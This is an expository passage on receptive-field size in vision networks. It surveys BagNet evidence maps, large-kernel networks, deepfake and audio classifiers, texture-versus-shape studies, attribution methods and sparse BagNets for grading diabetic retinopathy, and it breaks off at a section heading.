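*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski et al., 2020) tested neural networks on closed contours. Each image was 256 pixels wide and contained a main figure made of three to nine straight lines, surrounded by 10 to 25 distractors of one or two lines each. The figure was closed in half of the images and had a gap of 20 to 50 pixels in the other half. People are thought to solve such tasks by following a line around and joining its parts, which requires information from distant parts of the image, so the researchers expected the task to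 be hard for neural networks.

A ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and then trained on 14,000 of these images reached 99.95% accuracy. Human participants reached 88.39% under harder conditions, in which they saw two images for a tenth of a second each and had to say which contained the closed figure. The comparison therefore does not show that the network is better at perceiving closed shapes.

BagNet-33 came close to 90% on the same task, where guessing gives 50%. Its evidence maps showed that most patches had logits near zero and that the strongest evidence for an open figure came from patches containing a short line with a free end. The distractors' lines were all at least 32 pixels long, about the width of a patch, but the main figure could contain shorter ones, so a short line with a free end could only belong to a main figure with a gap. The absence of such a patch was evidence for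 a closed figure.

The researchers had tried to prevent this kind of solution by generating the images in pairs that had the same distractors and differed only in whether the main figure was closed. The cue remained because the minimum length applied to the distractors but not to the main figure. People do not easily notice such regularities, but the BagNet's map revealed this one.

Funke and colleagues then asked whether ResNet-50 used the same cue. They tested both networks, without further training, on new versions of the images. In one version the distractors had one long and one short line, so short lines with free ends appeared everywhere. BagNet-33 failed on these images, but ResNet-50 still did well, so its success did not depend heavily on that cue. However, ResNet-50's accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines changed in width or colour, which people would hardly notice, so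 it had probably not learned a general idea of closedness either.

The test gives one-sided evidence. If a restricted network does well, most of the task can be solved from local features, whatever the task's designers intended. If it does badly, the cause could be the small receptive field, too few weights, or poor training. Neither result shows how an unrestricted network solves the task.

### Very large kernels

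Other researchers have instead made the kernels much larger. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31*, built a network called RepLKNet and trained it with kernels from 3 to 31 positions wide. They used depth-wise convolutions, in which each kernel is applied to only one feature map, so going from the smallest to the largest kernels added only 18.6% to the computation and 10.4% to the number of weights.

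They measured top-1 accuracy on ImageNet and the average overlap between predicted and true regions on ADE20K, a dataset in which the network must label every pixel of a scene.

| Kernel widths in the four stages | ImageNet top-1 (%) | ADE20K overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 82.11 | 46.05 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 82.73 | 48.05 |
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 83.02 | 48.35 |
| 31, 29, 27, 13 | 83.07 | 49.17 |

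ImageNet accuracy rose by about one point, and hardly at all beyond a width of 13. Scene labelling accuracy rose by three points and was still improving at the largest size. This makes sense because a grey pixel may belong to a road, a wall or the sky, and its surroundings help determine which.

The larger kernels in this experiment widen the effective receptive field, so the experiment does not simply extend the BagNet results to larger fields. Even the version with 3 by 3 kernels has a theoretical receptive field wider than the 224-pixel image, because its third stage, with 18 blocks and a spacing of 16 pixels, alone adds 18 × 2 × 16 = 576 pixels. The effective receptive field grows in proportion to kernel width but only with the square root of depth. Ding and colleagues measured it on images 1,024 pixels wide. Half of the influence on a central unit came from 3.2% of the image area in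 ResNet-101 and from 43.2% in RepLKNet with the largest kernels. Adding 51 layers to ResNet-101 raised its share only to 3.9%.

Large kernels seem to help only if the network can still use local features. In MobileNet V2, a small network for phones, widening the kernels from 3 to 13 raised ImageNet accuracy from 71.76% to 72.53%, but in a version without skip connections, the same change cut accuracy from 68.67% to 53.98%. The researchers attribute this difference to skip connections letting information bypass the large kernels, so that the network behaves like a mixture of networks with different receptive fields and can still pick up small details. They also trained a small kernel beside each large one and merged the two after training, which improved accuracy further.

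Wider kernels also changed which features the networks used. Researchers test this with images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, and count how often the network chooses the class that matches the shape. RepLKNet with large kernels chose the shape more often than a Swin transformer of similar design, whose self-attention works within local windows. RepLKNet with 3 by 3 kernels chose the shape at a rate very close to that of ResNet-152. Since kernel size was the main difference between the two RepLKNets, Ding and colleagues attribute the use of shape to the effective receptive field rather than to self-attention itself.

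Later work found similar results in other architectures. *Large Separable Kernel Attention* (2023) found that the internal features of its networks contained more information about shape and less about texture as the kernels grew. *FFT-based Dynamic Token Mixer for Vision* (2023) reported more use of shape in networks that filter the whole image through a Fourier transform, which is equivalent to using a very large kernel.

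Factors other than field size also affect how much a network relies on shape. According to *Scaling Up Your Kernels* (2024), UniRepLKNet makes 20% more decisions by shape than its predecessor RepLKNet, although both have large kernels. Training also matters. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) compared ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with vision transformers. The transformers relied more on shape when the networks learned from class labels, but the difference almost disappeared when they learned from images paired with captions, as in CLIP.

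### Where a smaller view generalises better

A smaller receptive field gives the network less information, so it can improve accuracy only by preventing the network from learning something misleading. This is most likely when local evidence is enough to determine the label and the larger arrangement of the image differs between the training data and the data the network is later used on. ImageNet does not meet the second condition because its training and test photographs come from the same collection. A pattern that spans the whole image is therefore as useful in testing as in training.

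Detecting computer-generated faces meets both conditions. In *What makes fake images detectable?*, Chai, Bau and colleagues (2020) reasoned that different generators get the overall structure of a face wrong in different ways but leave similar flaws in small details such as hair. They kept only the first one to five of the 12 blocks of Xception, an ordinary convolutional network, and added a 1 by 1 convolution that labels each patch as real or fake. They trained the network to predict the image's label from every patch separately. The final score was the average of the patch probabilities, so here the map divides up a probability rather than a logit, and each of n patches can contribute at most 1/n to the score.

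The researchers trained the networks on real photographs of celebrities and fakes from one generator, Progressive GAN, then tested them on fakes from other generators and on FFHQ, a more varied set of faces. The table gives average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks fakes above real images. A perfect detector scores 100, and random guessing scores about 50.

| Network | Receptive field (pixels) | StyleGAN | Gaussian mixture model | StyleGAN, FFHQ faces | StyleGAN2, FFHQ faces |
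|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception, 1 block | 19 | 98.68 | 76.21 | 81.35 | 77.40 |
| Xception, 2 blocks | 43 | 99.99 | 91.38 | 90.12 | 90.85 |
| Xception, 3 blocks | 91 | 100.0 | 80.96 | 92.91 | 91.45 |
| Xception, 4 blocks | 187 | 99.99 | 42.82 | 95.85 | 90.62 |
| Xception, 5 blocks | 263 | 100.0 | 48.92 | 93.09 | 89.08 |
| Full Xception | whole image | 99.75 | 40.98 | 85.69 | 74.33 |

Every network in the table scored 100 on new images from the generator it had trained on, and the networks also did well on images from StyleGAN, which resembles that generator. Their scores differed on less familiar images. The full network did worse than guessing on faces from the Gaussian mixture model, a statistical method with no convolutional layers, while the network with a 43-pixel field scored 91.38. The best field size varied between tests. Wider fields, up to 187 pixels, worked better on the FFHQ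 faces, and a 19-pixel field was too small for most tests.

A shortened network also has fewer weights, which could itself reduce overfitting. To separate the effect of size from that of the receptive field, Chai and colleagues added two blocks with 1 by 1 kernels to the network with a 43-pixel field, which increased the number of weights but left the field unchanged. Its score on the mixture model stayed at 91.54, whereas the network with a 187-pixel field had scored 42.82, so the field was the cause at least on that test. On the FFHQ faces, the extended network lost one to two points, so size may also have a small effect.

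The 43-pixel network, trained on the same images, lost its advantage on a generator called Glow, where it scored 46.35, no better than guessing. A full-sized network trained on blurred and compressed copies of its images scored 97.32. Altering the training images can therefore also stop a network from learning misleading patterns, and here it worked better than a small receptive field.

The patch scores showed that the most detectable flaws were mostly in hair and background, often in patches that contained a boundary, such as the line between hair and skin. When the researchers adjusted the generator to fool the detector, accuracy fell from 100% to below 65%. Accuracy recovered with a newly trained detector, which relied less on the background and more on facial features. Plain backgrounds were evidently easier for the generator to fix than textured areas.

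### Separate detectors for parts of the face

Schwarcz and Chellappa (2021), in *Finding Facial Forgery Artifacts with Parts-Based Detectors*, used the two-block version of Xception to find out which parts of a manipulated face reveal the manipulation. They trained separate detectors for the eyes, nose, mouth and chin. Each detector had to produce high values inside its region and low values elsewhere for a fake image, and low values everywhere for a real one.

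A network with a large receptive field could use the whole face to detect that an image is fake, then find the eyes and mark them, without using any flaw in the eyes. A 43-pixel field prevents this because a unit over the eyes receives no information from the chin. However, areas outside the chosen region can still affect the result, because the final step averages the whole map and only training keeps the values outside the region low.

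The researchers trained detectors on one manipulation method and tested them on others. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a detector ranks a random fake above a random real image. After training on Face2Face, which transfers expressions, the eye detector scored 0.76 and the chin detector 0.75 on the face-swapping method Deepfakes. The mouth detector scored 0.53, the shortened network not restricted to a region 0.70, and the full Xception, which used the whole face, 0.58. When trained on another method, NeuralTextures, and tested on Deepfakes, the chin detector again beat the full network, 0.84 to 0.59.

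Detectors trained on Deepfakes transferred much worse to a method called FaceSwap, scoring between 0.33 and 0.49 regardless of receptive field size. A small receptive field can only help if the new fakes share local flaws with the old ones.

### Detectors with 9-pixel patches

In *Real-Time Deepfake Detection in the Real-World*, Cavia, Horwitz and colleagues (2024) built LaDeDa, a deepfake detector modeled on BagNet, with a receptive field of 9 by 9 pixels. They trained it on images from one generator and tested it on images from 16, including DALL-E and several other text-to-image systems. Its mean average precision was 98.9%, compared with 96.7% for the best earlier method and 94.9% for the patch detector of Chai and colleagues.

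The task needed very little computation per patch. Tiny-LaDeDa, a second network trained to reproduce LaDeDa's patch scores, has only four convolutional layers with eight channels each, yet its average precision was only about a point lower than LaDeDa's. It is too small to represent a face or a room, so the flaws it detects must be simple patterns in neighbouring pixels.

Those patterns may not all come from the generators. In the standard test collections, the real images are usually JPEG files, which lose some detail in compression, while the fakes are PNG files, which lose none. In 2020, Chai and colleagues found that a full ResNet-18 scored between 47 and 79 on unfamiliar generators and faces when real and fake images were processed identically, but 100 on every test when the file formats differed. A detector with small patches is well suited to picking up traces of compression, so a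 high score on such a collection is weak evidence that it can detect fakes.

Cavia and colleagues checked this with images from Reddit, X and Facebook, which people had resized, edited and compressed in many ways. Six detectors trained on the standard data, including LaDeDa, had mean average precisions from 47.8% to 79.9%. The team then trained LaDeDa on images from one platform and tested it on the others, where it reached 93.7%, the best result of the methods compared. Small patches were still useful on realistic images, but only after training had removed the difference in file formats.

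*Nearly Solved?* (2024) also objects that a detector which relies only on such small patches is likely to be fragile. Features that fit into 9 by 9 pixels can predict the label well and still be easy to disturb with changes too slight for people to notice. LaDeDa cannot use larger structures to compensate when that happens.

### Recognising places by their sound

Audio classification also provides evidence that a smaller receptive field reduces overfitting. In acoustic scene classification, a network identifies the kind of place where a short recording was made, such as a park or a metro station. The input is a spectrogram, an image with time on one axis and frequency on the other. Deep networks such as ResNet had outperformed the older VGG design on photographs but did no better on these recordings.

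In *The Receptive Field as a Regularizer in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Koutini, Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues (2019) suspected that ResNet's receptive field was too large. They reduced it to 135 pixels, the same as that of a successful VGG network, by replacing many of the 3 by 3 kernels with 1 by 1 kernels, as BagNet does. They tested the modified network on data from three years of DCASE, a public sound recognition competition.

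| Network | 2016 data | 2017 data | 2018 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 82.99% | 67.90% | 74.56% |
| ResNet | 83.17% | 67.19% | 71.05% |
| ResNet with a smaller field | 87.09% | 72.41% | 75.71% |

The gain of four to five points did not depend on how the researchers shrank the field. When they removed layers instead of changing kernels, the network had 3.3 million weights instead of 6.1 million, but its accuracy was similar. They found the same pattern when they varied the field through the pooling layers, which have no weights, so the size of the field mattered more than the number of weights.

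When Koutini and colleagues varied the receptive field from 23 to 583 pixels, accuracy was highest in the middle of the range. Networks with very small fields did badly even on the training data, because each unit had too little information. With very large fields, training error kept falling while accuracy on new recordings got worse, the usual sign of overfitting. The effect was stronger for the 2017 and 2018 data, where the test recordings differed more from the training recordings. The training sets were also small, at 10 to 17 hours of sound. The researchers note that very deep networks had performed well in earlier work with 70 million audio clips, so a large field may do less harm when there is enough data.

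*Receptive-field-regularized CNN variants for acoustic scene classification* (2019) later used the method to adapt other image networks to sound, and *Low-Complexity Models for Acoustic Scene Classification Based on Receptive Field Regularization* (2020) applied it to networks with few weights.

Koutini and colleagues also tested whether widening the field in time or in frequency lowered accuracy. They kept the field at 135 pixels along one axis of the spectrogram and varied it along the other. Extending it in time made little difference, as long as it was not too short, but extending it in frequency lowered accuracy. The spectrograms have 256 frequency bands, so a field of 135 covers about half of them, and the largest fields cover them all. For example, if the training recordings from one airport combine loudspeaker announcements with a low hum from the ventilation, a unit that covers every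 frequency can learn the combination and then fail at an airport with a different hum, while a unit that covers only the upper half can still recognise the announcements.

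## Do ordinary networks also rely on local features?

A BagNet's evidence map is exact for the BagNet that produced it. It could also help explain a more accurate network, but only if that network makes decisions in much the same way. Brendel and Bethge argued that many popular networks do, at least in part. They thought deep networks had overtaken the older bag-of-features systems mostly through better tuning rather than a different strategy. They compared BagNets with VGG-16, ResNet-50 and two deeper networks, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169.

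### Similar outputs

The correlation between BagNet logits and those of VGG-16 was 0.70 for BagNet-9, 0.79 for BagNet-17 and 0.88 for BagNet-33. BagNet-33 also tended to do badly on the same classes as ordinary networks.

Any two accurate classifiers would show some of this agreement. A photograph of a tabby cat should produce high logits for cats and low ones for trucks, whether the network uses the fur or the animal's outline. Some ImageNet classes are also hard to tell apart by any method. Brendel and Bethge call the correlation only a first hint, because it does not show how a network arrives at its logits.

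An experiment by Karjauv shows that networks with similar accuracy can differ greatly in their use of local evidence. Karjauv trained two ResNet-18 networks that differed only in the classifier after the average pooling, which had a single linear layer in one network and three layers in the other. Their top-1 accuracies on ImageNet were 70.5% and 71.4%. Karjauv then applied each classifier to single cells of the last feature grid instead of the average. The linear classifier gave the right class for 52.8% of the cells on the object, but the three-layer classifier did so for only 16.3%. The network with the three-layer classifier may depend on combinations of features that appear only after pooling.

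### Scrambled images

A bag-of-features model ignores where features are, so a network that works this way should still recognise a scrambled image. Scrambling an image by cutting it into pieces creates new edges, so Brendel and Bethge used a texture synthesis algorithm instead. It generates a new image in which VGG's features occur together about as often as in the original, but in different places. VGG-16's accuracy fell from 90.1% on the original images to 79.4% on these "texturised" ones, although people find many of them very hard to recognise.

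VGG-16 can therefore recognise most pictures without their overall arrangement. However, the algorithm preserves statistics of VGG's own features, which favours VGG over a human viewer. The algorithm also fails for ResNet and DenseNet, for reasons that researchers did not fully understand in 2019, so the test gives no comparable figure for these deeper networks.

### Whether distant parts interact

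In a BagNet, the effects of changes far apart in the image add up exactly. Brendel and Bethge measured how closely this holds for ordinary networks. They divided each image into squares and selected every second square in every second row, about a quarter of the image. They masked these squares both all together and one at a time, filling each with its average colour. They then calculated the correlation between the drop in the logit when all the squares were masked together and the sum of the drops when each was masked alone.

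Suppose two squares each contain one eye of a cat. If masking either eye lowers the logit by 2 and masking both lowers it by 4, the eyes do not interact. If one visible eye is enough for the network, masking either eye alone might not lower the logit at all, while masking both lowers it by 4.

VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, while the deeper and more accurate networks showed more. This test comes closer to the mechanism than a comparison of outputs, but a high correlation does not prove that the effects add up. If the joint drop were always half the sum of the separate drops, the correlation would still be perfect. The test also removes parts without moving them, so it does not directly measure whether a network responds to their arrangement.

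### Masking what the BagNet map highlights

Brendel and Bethge also used BagNet maps to choose which parts of an image to hide from another network. They masked the 100 squares of 8 by 8 pixels with the highest map values, about 13% of the image, and recorded the probability the network still assigned to its leading class. A lower probability means the masked regions mattered more to the network. They compared the BagNet maps with four post-hoc methods, all of which had full access to the network under test.

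| Source of the map | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-169 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.158 | 0.281 | 0.394 | 0.339 |
| BagNet-17 | 0.151 | 0.263 | 0.371 | 0.326 |
| BagNet-33 | 0.193 | 0.291 | 0.393 | 0.359 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.162 | 0.379 | 0.479 | 0.423 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.250 | 0.492 | 0.580 | 0.515 |
| LRP | 0.326 | 0.545 | 0.614 | 0.571 |
| Saliency | 0.369 | 0.528 | 0.602 | 0.589 |

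Although they come from a different network, the BagNet maps beat all four methods, except that DeepLIFT did better than BagNet-33 on VGG-16. This shows that the two kinds of network rely on much the same regions, but not that they process them in the same way. Hiding a dog's face would hurt both a network that adds up patches of fur and one that depends on how the eyes and nose are arranged.

The table suggests that success in this test does not measure how similarly two networks work. BagNet-17 has the best maps for every network, although the logits of BagNet-33 are closer to those of VGG-16. BagNet-9 also beats BagNet-33 on three of the four networks. Narrower patches may simply locate the evidence more precisely. The BagNets' scores are also 8 pixels apart, which matches the size of the masked squares.

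The deeper networks kept more of their confidence than VGG-16 did, regardless of which map was used for the masking. Brendel and Bethge interpreted this and the stronger interactions as a sign that deeper networks use larger spatial relationships. Their results therefore support the comparison with a bag of features much better for VGG-16 than for the deeper networks that replaced it.

### Texture against shape

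A well-known experiment appeared to extend the claim to ResNet-50. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested how networks classify images whose texture and shape suggest different categories. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 pictures from 16 categories, such as a cat with elephant skin. Human participants saw a picture for 300 milliseconds, then clicked one of 16 icons.

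The researchers counted only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People's answers matched the shape in 95.9% of these cases, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

Local evidence can include shape as well as texture, though. A flamingo's beak, for example, is a shape small enough to fit in a BagNet patch. Some of the "textures" in the experiment were pictures of many repeated objects, such as rows of bottles, and each bottle has its own shape. A network that follows texture in this test may be responding to small shapes.

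Geirhos and colleagues also tested reliance on local evidence more directly. They repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that surface patterns no longer predicted the label. BagNet-33 was 6.5 points behind ResNet-50 in top-5 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, but 30 points behind when they trained and tested both networks on the repainted images (48.9% against 79.0%). BagNet-9 reached only 10.0%. ResNet-50 can evidently learn to use larger structures when small ones are not enough. After this training, it classified by shape in 81% of the conflict cases, so its earlier preference for texture came from the training images and not from the architecture alone.

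### Disputes about the texture result

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to the design of the conflict pictures. The texture source also contributed colours and pieces of outline. Its patterns covered the background as well as the object, so they took up more of the image than the shape did. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

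The shape score also ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the score as the number of correct shape answers divided by the total number of correct shape and texture answers. A network that gives 50 shape answers and 50 texture answers to 100 pictures therefore scores 50%, and so does a network that gives 5 of each and gets the other 90 wrong.

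Burgert and colleagues therefore measured instead how much accuracy a network loses when one kind of information is weakened in ordinary photographs. They smoothed away fine patterns to reduce texture, and they cut images into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape. They intended a 3 by 3 grid to destroy the overall shape, and a 6 by 6 grid to destroy local shapes too. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each observer kept on 800 photographs from 16 categories.

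| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the 6 by 6 shuffle than from the loss of texture, so Burgert and colleagues concluded that it relies mainly on local shape. Their conclusion contradicts the claim about texture but is compatible with Brendel and Bethge's claim, because their patches can contain small shapes. The modern training recipe more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept in the 6 by 6 shuffle, without changing the architecture.

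It is hard to infer a network's receptive field from the shuffle results. The pieces of the 6 by 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, slightly more than a BagNet-33 patch. But BagNet-33 takes its patches at fixed steps of 8 pixels, so all but about 16 of its 576 patches would cross a seam between pieces. A network that used nothing wider than 33 pixels could therefore also do badly in this test. Success in the 3 by 3 shuffle doesn't show that an observer ignores arrangement either, since people kept almost all of their accuracy, and a piece 75 pixels wide can still show a whole head.

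Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, raised a further objection. Shuffling may simply destroy more useful information than smoothing does, in which case a larger loss of accuracy says little about the network. They built a common scale from fixed, hand-designed image features. On this scale, J is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, and the damage done by an alteration is

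```
damage = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)
```

If J falls from 2 to 1.5, for example, the damage is 0.25. When Jiang and colleagues compared blurring with distortions of shape that did equal damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring. This reverses the conclusion of Burgert and colleagues. The common scale may not be the only reason, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced the shuffle with a smooth warping, which creates no seams. Their scale also measures damage to hand-designed features, and the same alteration may damage a network's learned features by a different amount.

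Geirhos and colleagues measured which cue determines a network's classification when texture and shape conflict, while the other two teams measured how much accuracy depends on each cue. As of 2026, researchers still dispute the relative importance of texture and shape in ordinary photographs, and the answer depends on how they weaken each cue.

### Same pieces, different objects

A test can also keep the local evidence fixed and change only the arrangement. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces. For instance, the pieces show a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A network gets a point only if it recognises both pictures. With nine categories, random guessing would get both right for one pair in 81, about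 1.2%.

The researchers tested 86 trained models. BagNets scored near chance, so the joins between pieces did not reveal the answer. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6%. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on images with captions, scored 77.8%, although the two had nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet. DINOv2, trained on images without labels, scored 61.1%. The best models came close to human performance.

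Doshi and colleagues then restricted the self-attention in DINOv2. When each small tile of the image could exchange information only with tiles at most two steps away, the score dropped sharply, especially when they restricted the middle layers. Blocking exchange only between nearby tiles had little effect. The high score therefore depends on long-range connections, which a BagNet does not have.

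Training on repainted images made ResNet-50 often classify by shape in the conflict test, but it hardly improved the anagram score. Apparently, a network can rely more on shape by using less texture, without getting better at combining distant parts of an image.

The anagrams are painting-like pictures on grey backgrounds, so they test what a network can do, not what it normally does with a photograph. SigLIP might still recognise most ImageNet photographs from local details. But since it can solve anagrams, a bag of small features cannot fully explain how it works.

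### What the background cells contain

The tests so far treat the network as a whole. One can also examine the final grid just before averaging, where each cell has its own class scores. If these cells depended only on the pixels beneath them, an ordinary class activation map would be nearly as trustworthy as a BagNet map.

Karjauv tested this on ImageNet photographs with boxes drawn around the objects. For each network, Karjauv counted the images in which at least one cell outside the boxes gave the object's class as its top prediction, then masked everything inside the boxes and counted again.

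| Network | Type | Object visible | Object hidden | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 34.5% | 28.7% | 5.8 |
| ConvNeXt | convolutional | 55.2% | 34.7% | 20.5 |
| EfficientNet | convolutional | 55.3% | 24.6% | 30.7 |
| Swin | transformer | 89.2% | 35.8% | 53.4 |
| MaxViT | mixed | 90.3% | 37.9% | 52.4 |

In Swin and MaxViT, background cells predicted the object's class in about nine images out of ten, but in only slightly more than a third of images once the object was hidden. Much of the evidence in these cells must have come from the object, because self-attention can pass information about the object to any cell. So a bright background cell in such a network's map is poor evidence that the background influenced the prediction.

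Karjauv contrasts these two models with the convolutional networks, whose background cells were less affected. The contrast is clear for ResNet-50 but not for EfficientNet. EfficientNet lost more than half of its background predictions, nearly as large a share as Swin, so convolution alone does not keep the final cells local.

The influence ran mainly from the object to the background. When Karjauv masked the background instead, the share of object cells classified correctly changed by less than two percentage points in every network.

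Some predictions in the background don't come from the object. With the object hidden, Swin still predicted "basketball" somewhere in the background of 96% of the basketball images, probably because of the players and the court. A BagNet could also pick up such context.

The small average drop for ResNet-50 also combines large changes in opposite directions. When the animal was hidden, the share of images with a correct background cell rose from 33.3% to 71.8% for the jacamar, a tropical bird, and from 32.7% to 55.1% for the tench. Some of these increases may be artefacts of the mask. In one photograph of a garden spider, ResNet-50 labelled parts of the web "spider web", but some of these labels changed to "garden spider" when a mask covered the animal. Karjauv used an image generator to remove the spider and then applied the same mask to the empty web. The labels changed again, and the colour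 of the mask made no difference. Masking may have had similar effects in Brendel and Bethge's tests.

### Tracing a cell back to its pixels

When researchers enlarge a class activation map to fit the image, they assume that each cell describes the area beneath it. Zhang and Günther (2026) tested this in *FAME* by selecting one cell and changing the image in many small steps to bring the cell's features towards zero. The cell is most sensitive to the pixels that changed most.

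In a photograph of a bear, some of ResNet-101's cells depended on a small area such as an ear, and others on much of the body and the surroundings. In two deep face recognition networks, cells at the top of the grid depended mainly on the middle of the face, so an enlarged map could highlight the forehead when the evidence came from the nose. In a shallower network, cells depended on areas closer to their own positions in the grid.

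Zhang and Günther showed example pictures but did not count how often cells are misplaced, and they did not test transformers. Their method may also mark pixels that could suppress a feature but did not help produce it. Still, one clear counterexample refutes the assumption that cells always represent the area beneath them.

Kim and colleagues define an instance-specific effective receptive field, a map that estimates how much each pixel contributed to one unit's output for one image.

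For convolutional networks, they build the map layer by layer. The feature vector v at one position is a sum of contributions c_i from positions in the layer below. Each of these positions receives the share

```
share_i = (c_i · v) / (v · v)
```

The shares add up to 1 because the contributions add up to v. A contribution that points in the same direction as v and is 0.6 times as long gets a share of 0.6, and one at right angles to v gets a share of 0. Repeating the calculation down to the input divides the credit among the pixels. For transformers, Kim and colleagues use a different method that follows contributions through the attention layers.

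They applied it to features inside a CLIP vision transformer. In early layers, features that responded far from their evidence were rare and mostly belonged to the class token, a summary vector with no position in the image. Such features were more common in later layers. One, which the researchers named "Despair", was most active over an irrelevant part of the background, while its estimated evidence was a heap of spilled pills elsewhere in the image.

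To check the estimates, Kim and colleagues added parts of the image to a blank canvas, starting with those ranked highest on the map. This generally restored a feature's activity faster than starting with the places where the feature was most active. The map is therefore a better guide to the evidence than the position of the active unit, but it is still an estimate, and they do not claim that it identifies causes. A BagNet needs no such estimate because the evidence can only come from within the patch.

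### How far the 2019 claim holds

There is good evidence that VGG-16 behaves like a bag of local features on ImageNet. This is partly true of a ResNet-50 with basic training, which still classifies images fairly well when overall shape is lost but shows more interaction between distant parts. It is a poor description of recent transformers such as SigLIP and DINOv2, which can recognise objects from arrangement alone. Even with the same ResNet-50 architecture, a new training recipe or new training images can change what the network relies on.

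A BagNet therefore cannot by itself explain an ordinary network's decisions. Its map can help an engineer choose which regions to examine, and the masking results show that it is often a good guide. But if a BagNet recognises a tench by the angler's fingers, the engineer still has to alter the fingers and run the ordinary network to learn whether it uses them too.

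## Do the evidence maps find the disease? Tests on medical images

A BagNet's map explains a decision exactly only if the BagNet itself makes that decision. On ImageNet this means a large loss of accuracy, but small patches suit many medical tasks better. The early signs of a disease may be spots a few pixels wide, scattered over an otherwise normal image, and a doctor may need to find only a few of them. A network that adds up local evidence then loses little by ignoring how distant parts of the image are arranged. Doctors can also mark the lesions by hand, so researchers can compare the map with those marks.

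### A sparse BagNet for diabetic retinopathy

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the small blood vessels of the retina, is the leading cause of blindness among people of working age. Its first signs are microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessels), small bleeds and fatty deposits called exudates. Doctors look for them in fundus photographs (colour pictures of the back of the eye) and grade the disease as 0 (none), 1 (mild), 2 (moderate), 3 (severe) or 4 (proliferative).

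Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading*, adapted BagNet-33 to these photographs, which they scaled to 512 by 512 pixels. Patches 33 pixels wide at steps of 8 pixels give a grid of 60 by 60, or 3,600 patches, if the network adds no border. The ordinary BagNet produced cluttered maps, with positive and negative scores all over the retina. The researchers therefore added an L1 penalty to the training loss, which charges the network for the absolute size of every patch logit:

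```
loss = CE(y, p) + λ Σ_(i,j,c) |A_c(i,j)|
```

CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label y. A_c(i,j) is the logit for class c of the patch at grid position (i, j), and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In their main experiment λ was 0.00005, so raising a positive patch logit by 1 increases the penalty by 0.00005. It also raises the image's logit by 1/3,600, or about 0.00028. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 50%, this lowers the cross-entropy by about 0.00014, which is more than the added penalty, so the total loss falls. At 90%, the cross-entropy falls by only 0.00003, so the total loss rises.

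A patch of normal retina occurs in both healthy and diseased eyes, so a high score for it improves the prediction on some images and worsens it on others. The penalty pushes such scores towards zero, but a patch with a bleed can keep its score because it occurs mostly in diseased eyes. The penalty applies only during training, and the image's logit is still the average of the patch logits, so the map remains exact.

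### What the penalty changed

Djoumessi and colleagues first trained networks to separate moderate or worse retinopathy from mild or none. The table gives each network's area under the ROC curve (AUC), its sensitivity (the share of diseased images it detects) and the precision of its evidence map (the share of patches with positive scores that contain a lesion). Precision was measured on 15 test images in which an ophthalmologist had marked the lesions.

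| Network | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.960 | 0.810 | not measured |
| BagNet-33 without the penalty | 0.957 | 0.779 | 0.219 |
| BagNet-33 with the penalty | 0.937 | 0.750 | 0.791 |

Both BagNets have the same receptive field, so small patches alone did not make the map match the ophthalmologist's annotations. Without the penalty, almost four in five positive patches contained no marked lesion, although the map was just as faithful.

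Part of the improvement comes from how the researchers measured precision. They counted every patch with a positive score equally, however weak the score. A map whose strongest patches all lie on lesions would still have low precision if hundreds of patches elsewhere scored just above zero.

The marks were also incomplete. The ophthalmologist looked again at the few patches that the sparse network had highlighted outside her marks, and judged that almost all probably contained a lesion she had missed. She knew the network had highlighted these patches, so her second look was not an independent check.

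The penalty lowered accuracy more for severe disease. The researchers also trained the networks to predict all five grades, and overall accuracy was 85.0% with the penalty and 86.4% without it. But the sparse BagNet recognised none of the severe cases (grade 3) and labelled 95% of them moderate, while the BagNet without the penalty recognised 52%. For proliferative disease (grade 4), the sparse BagNet recognised 22% of cases and the BagNet without the penalty 43%. These losses have little effect on overall accuracy because the two grades make up only about 4% of the images.

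The penalty must account for much of the failure, since the BagNet without it uses the same small patches and did much better. Djoumessi and colleagues suggest that the architecture is not designed for the larger lesions in these grades, but this can't fully explain the failure.

### Accuracy compared with ResNet-50

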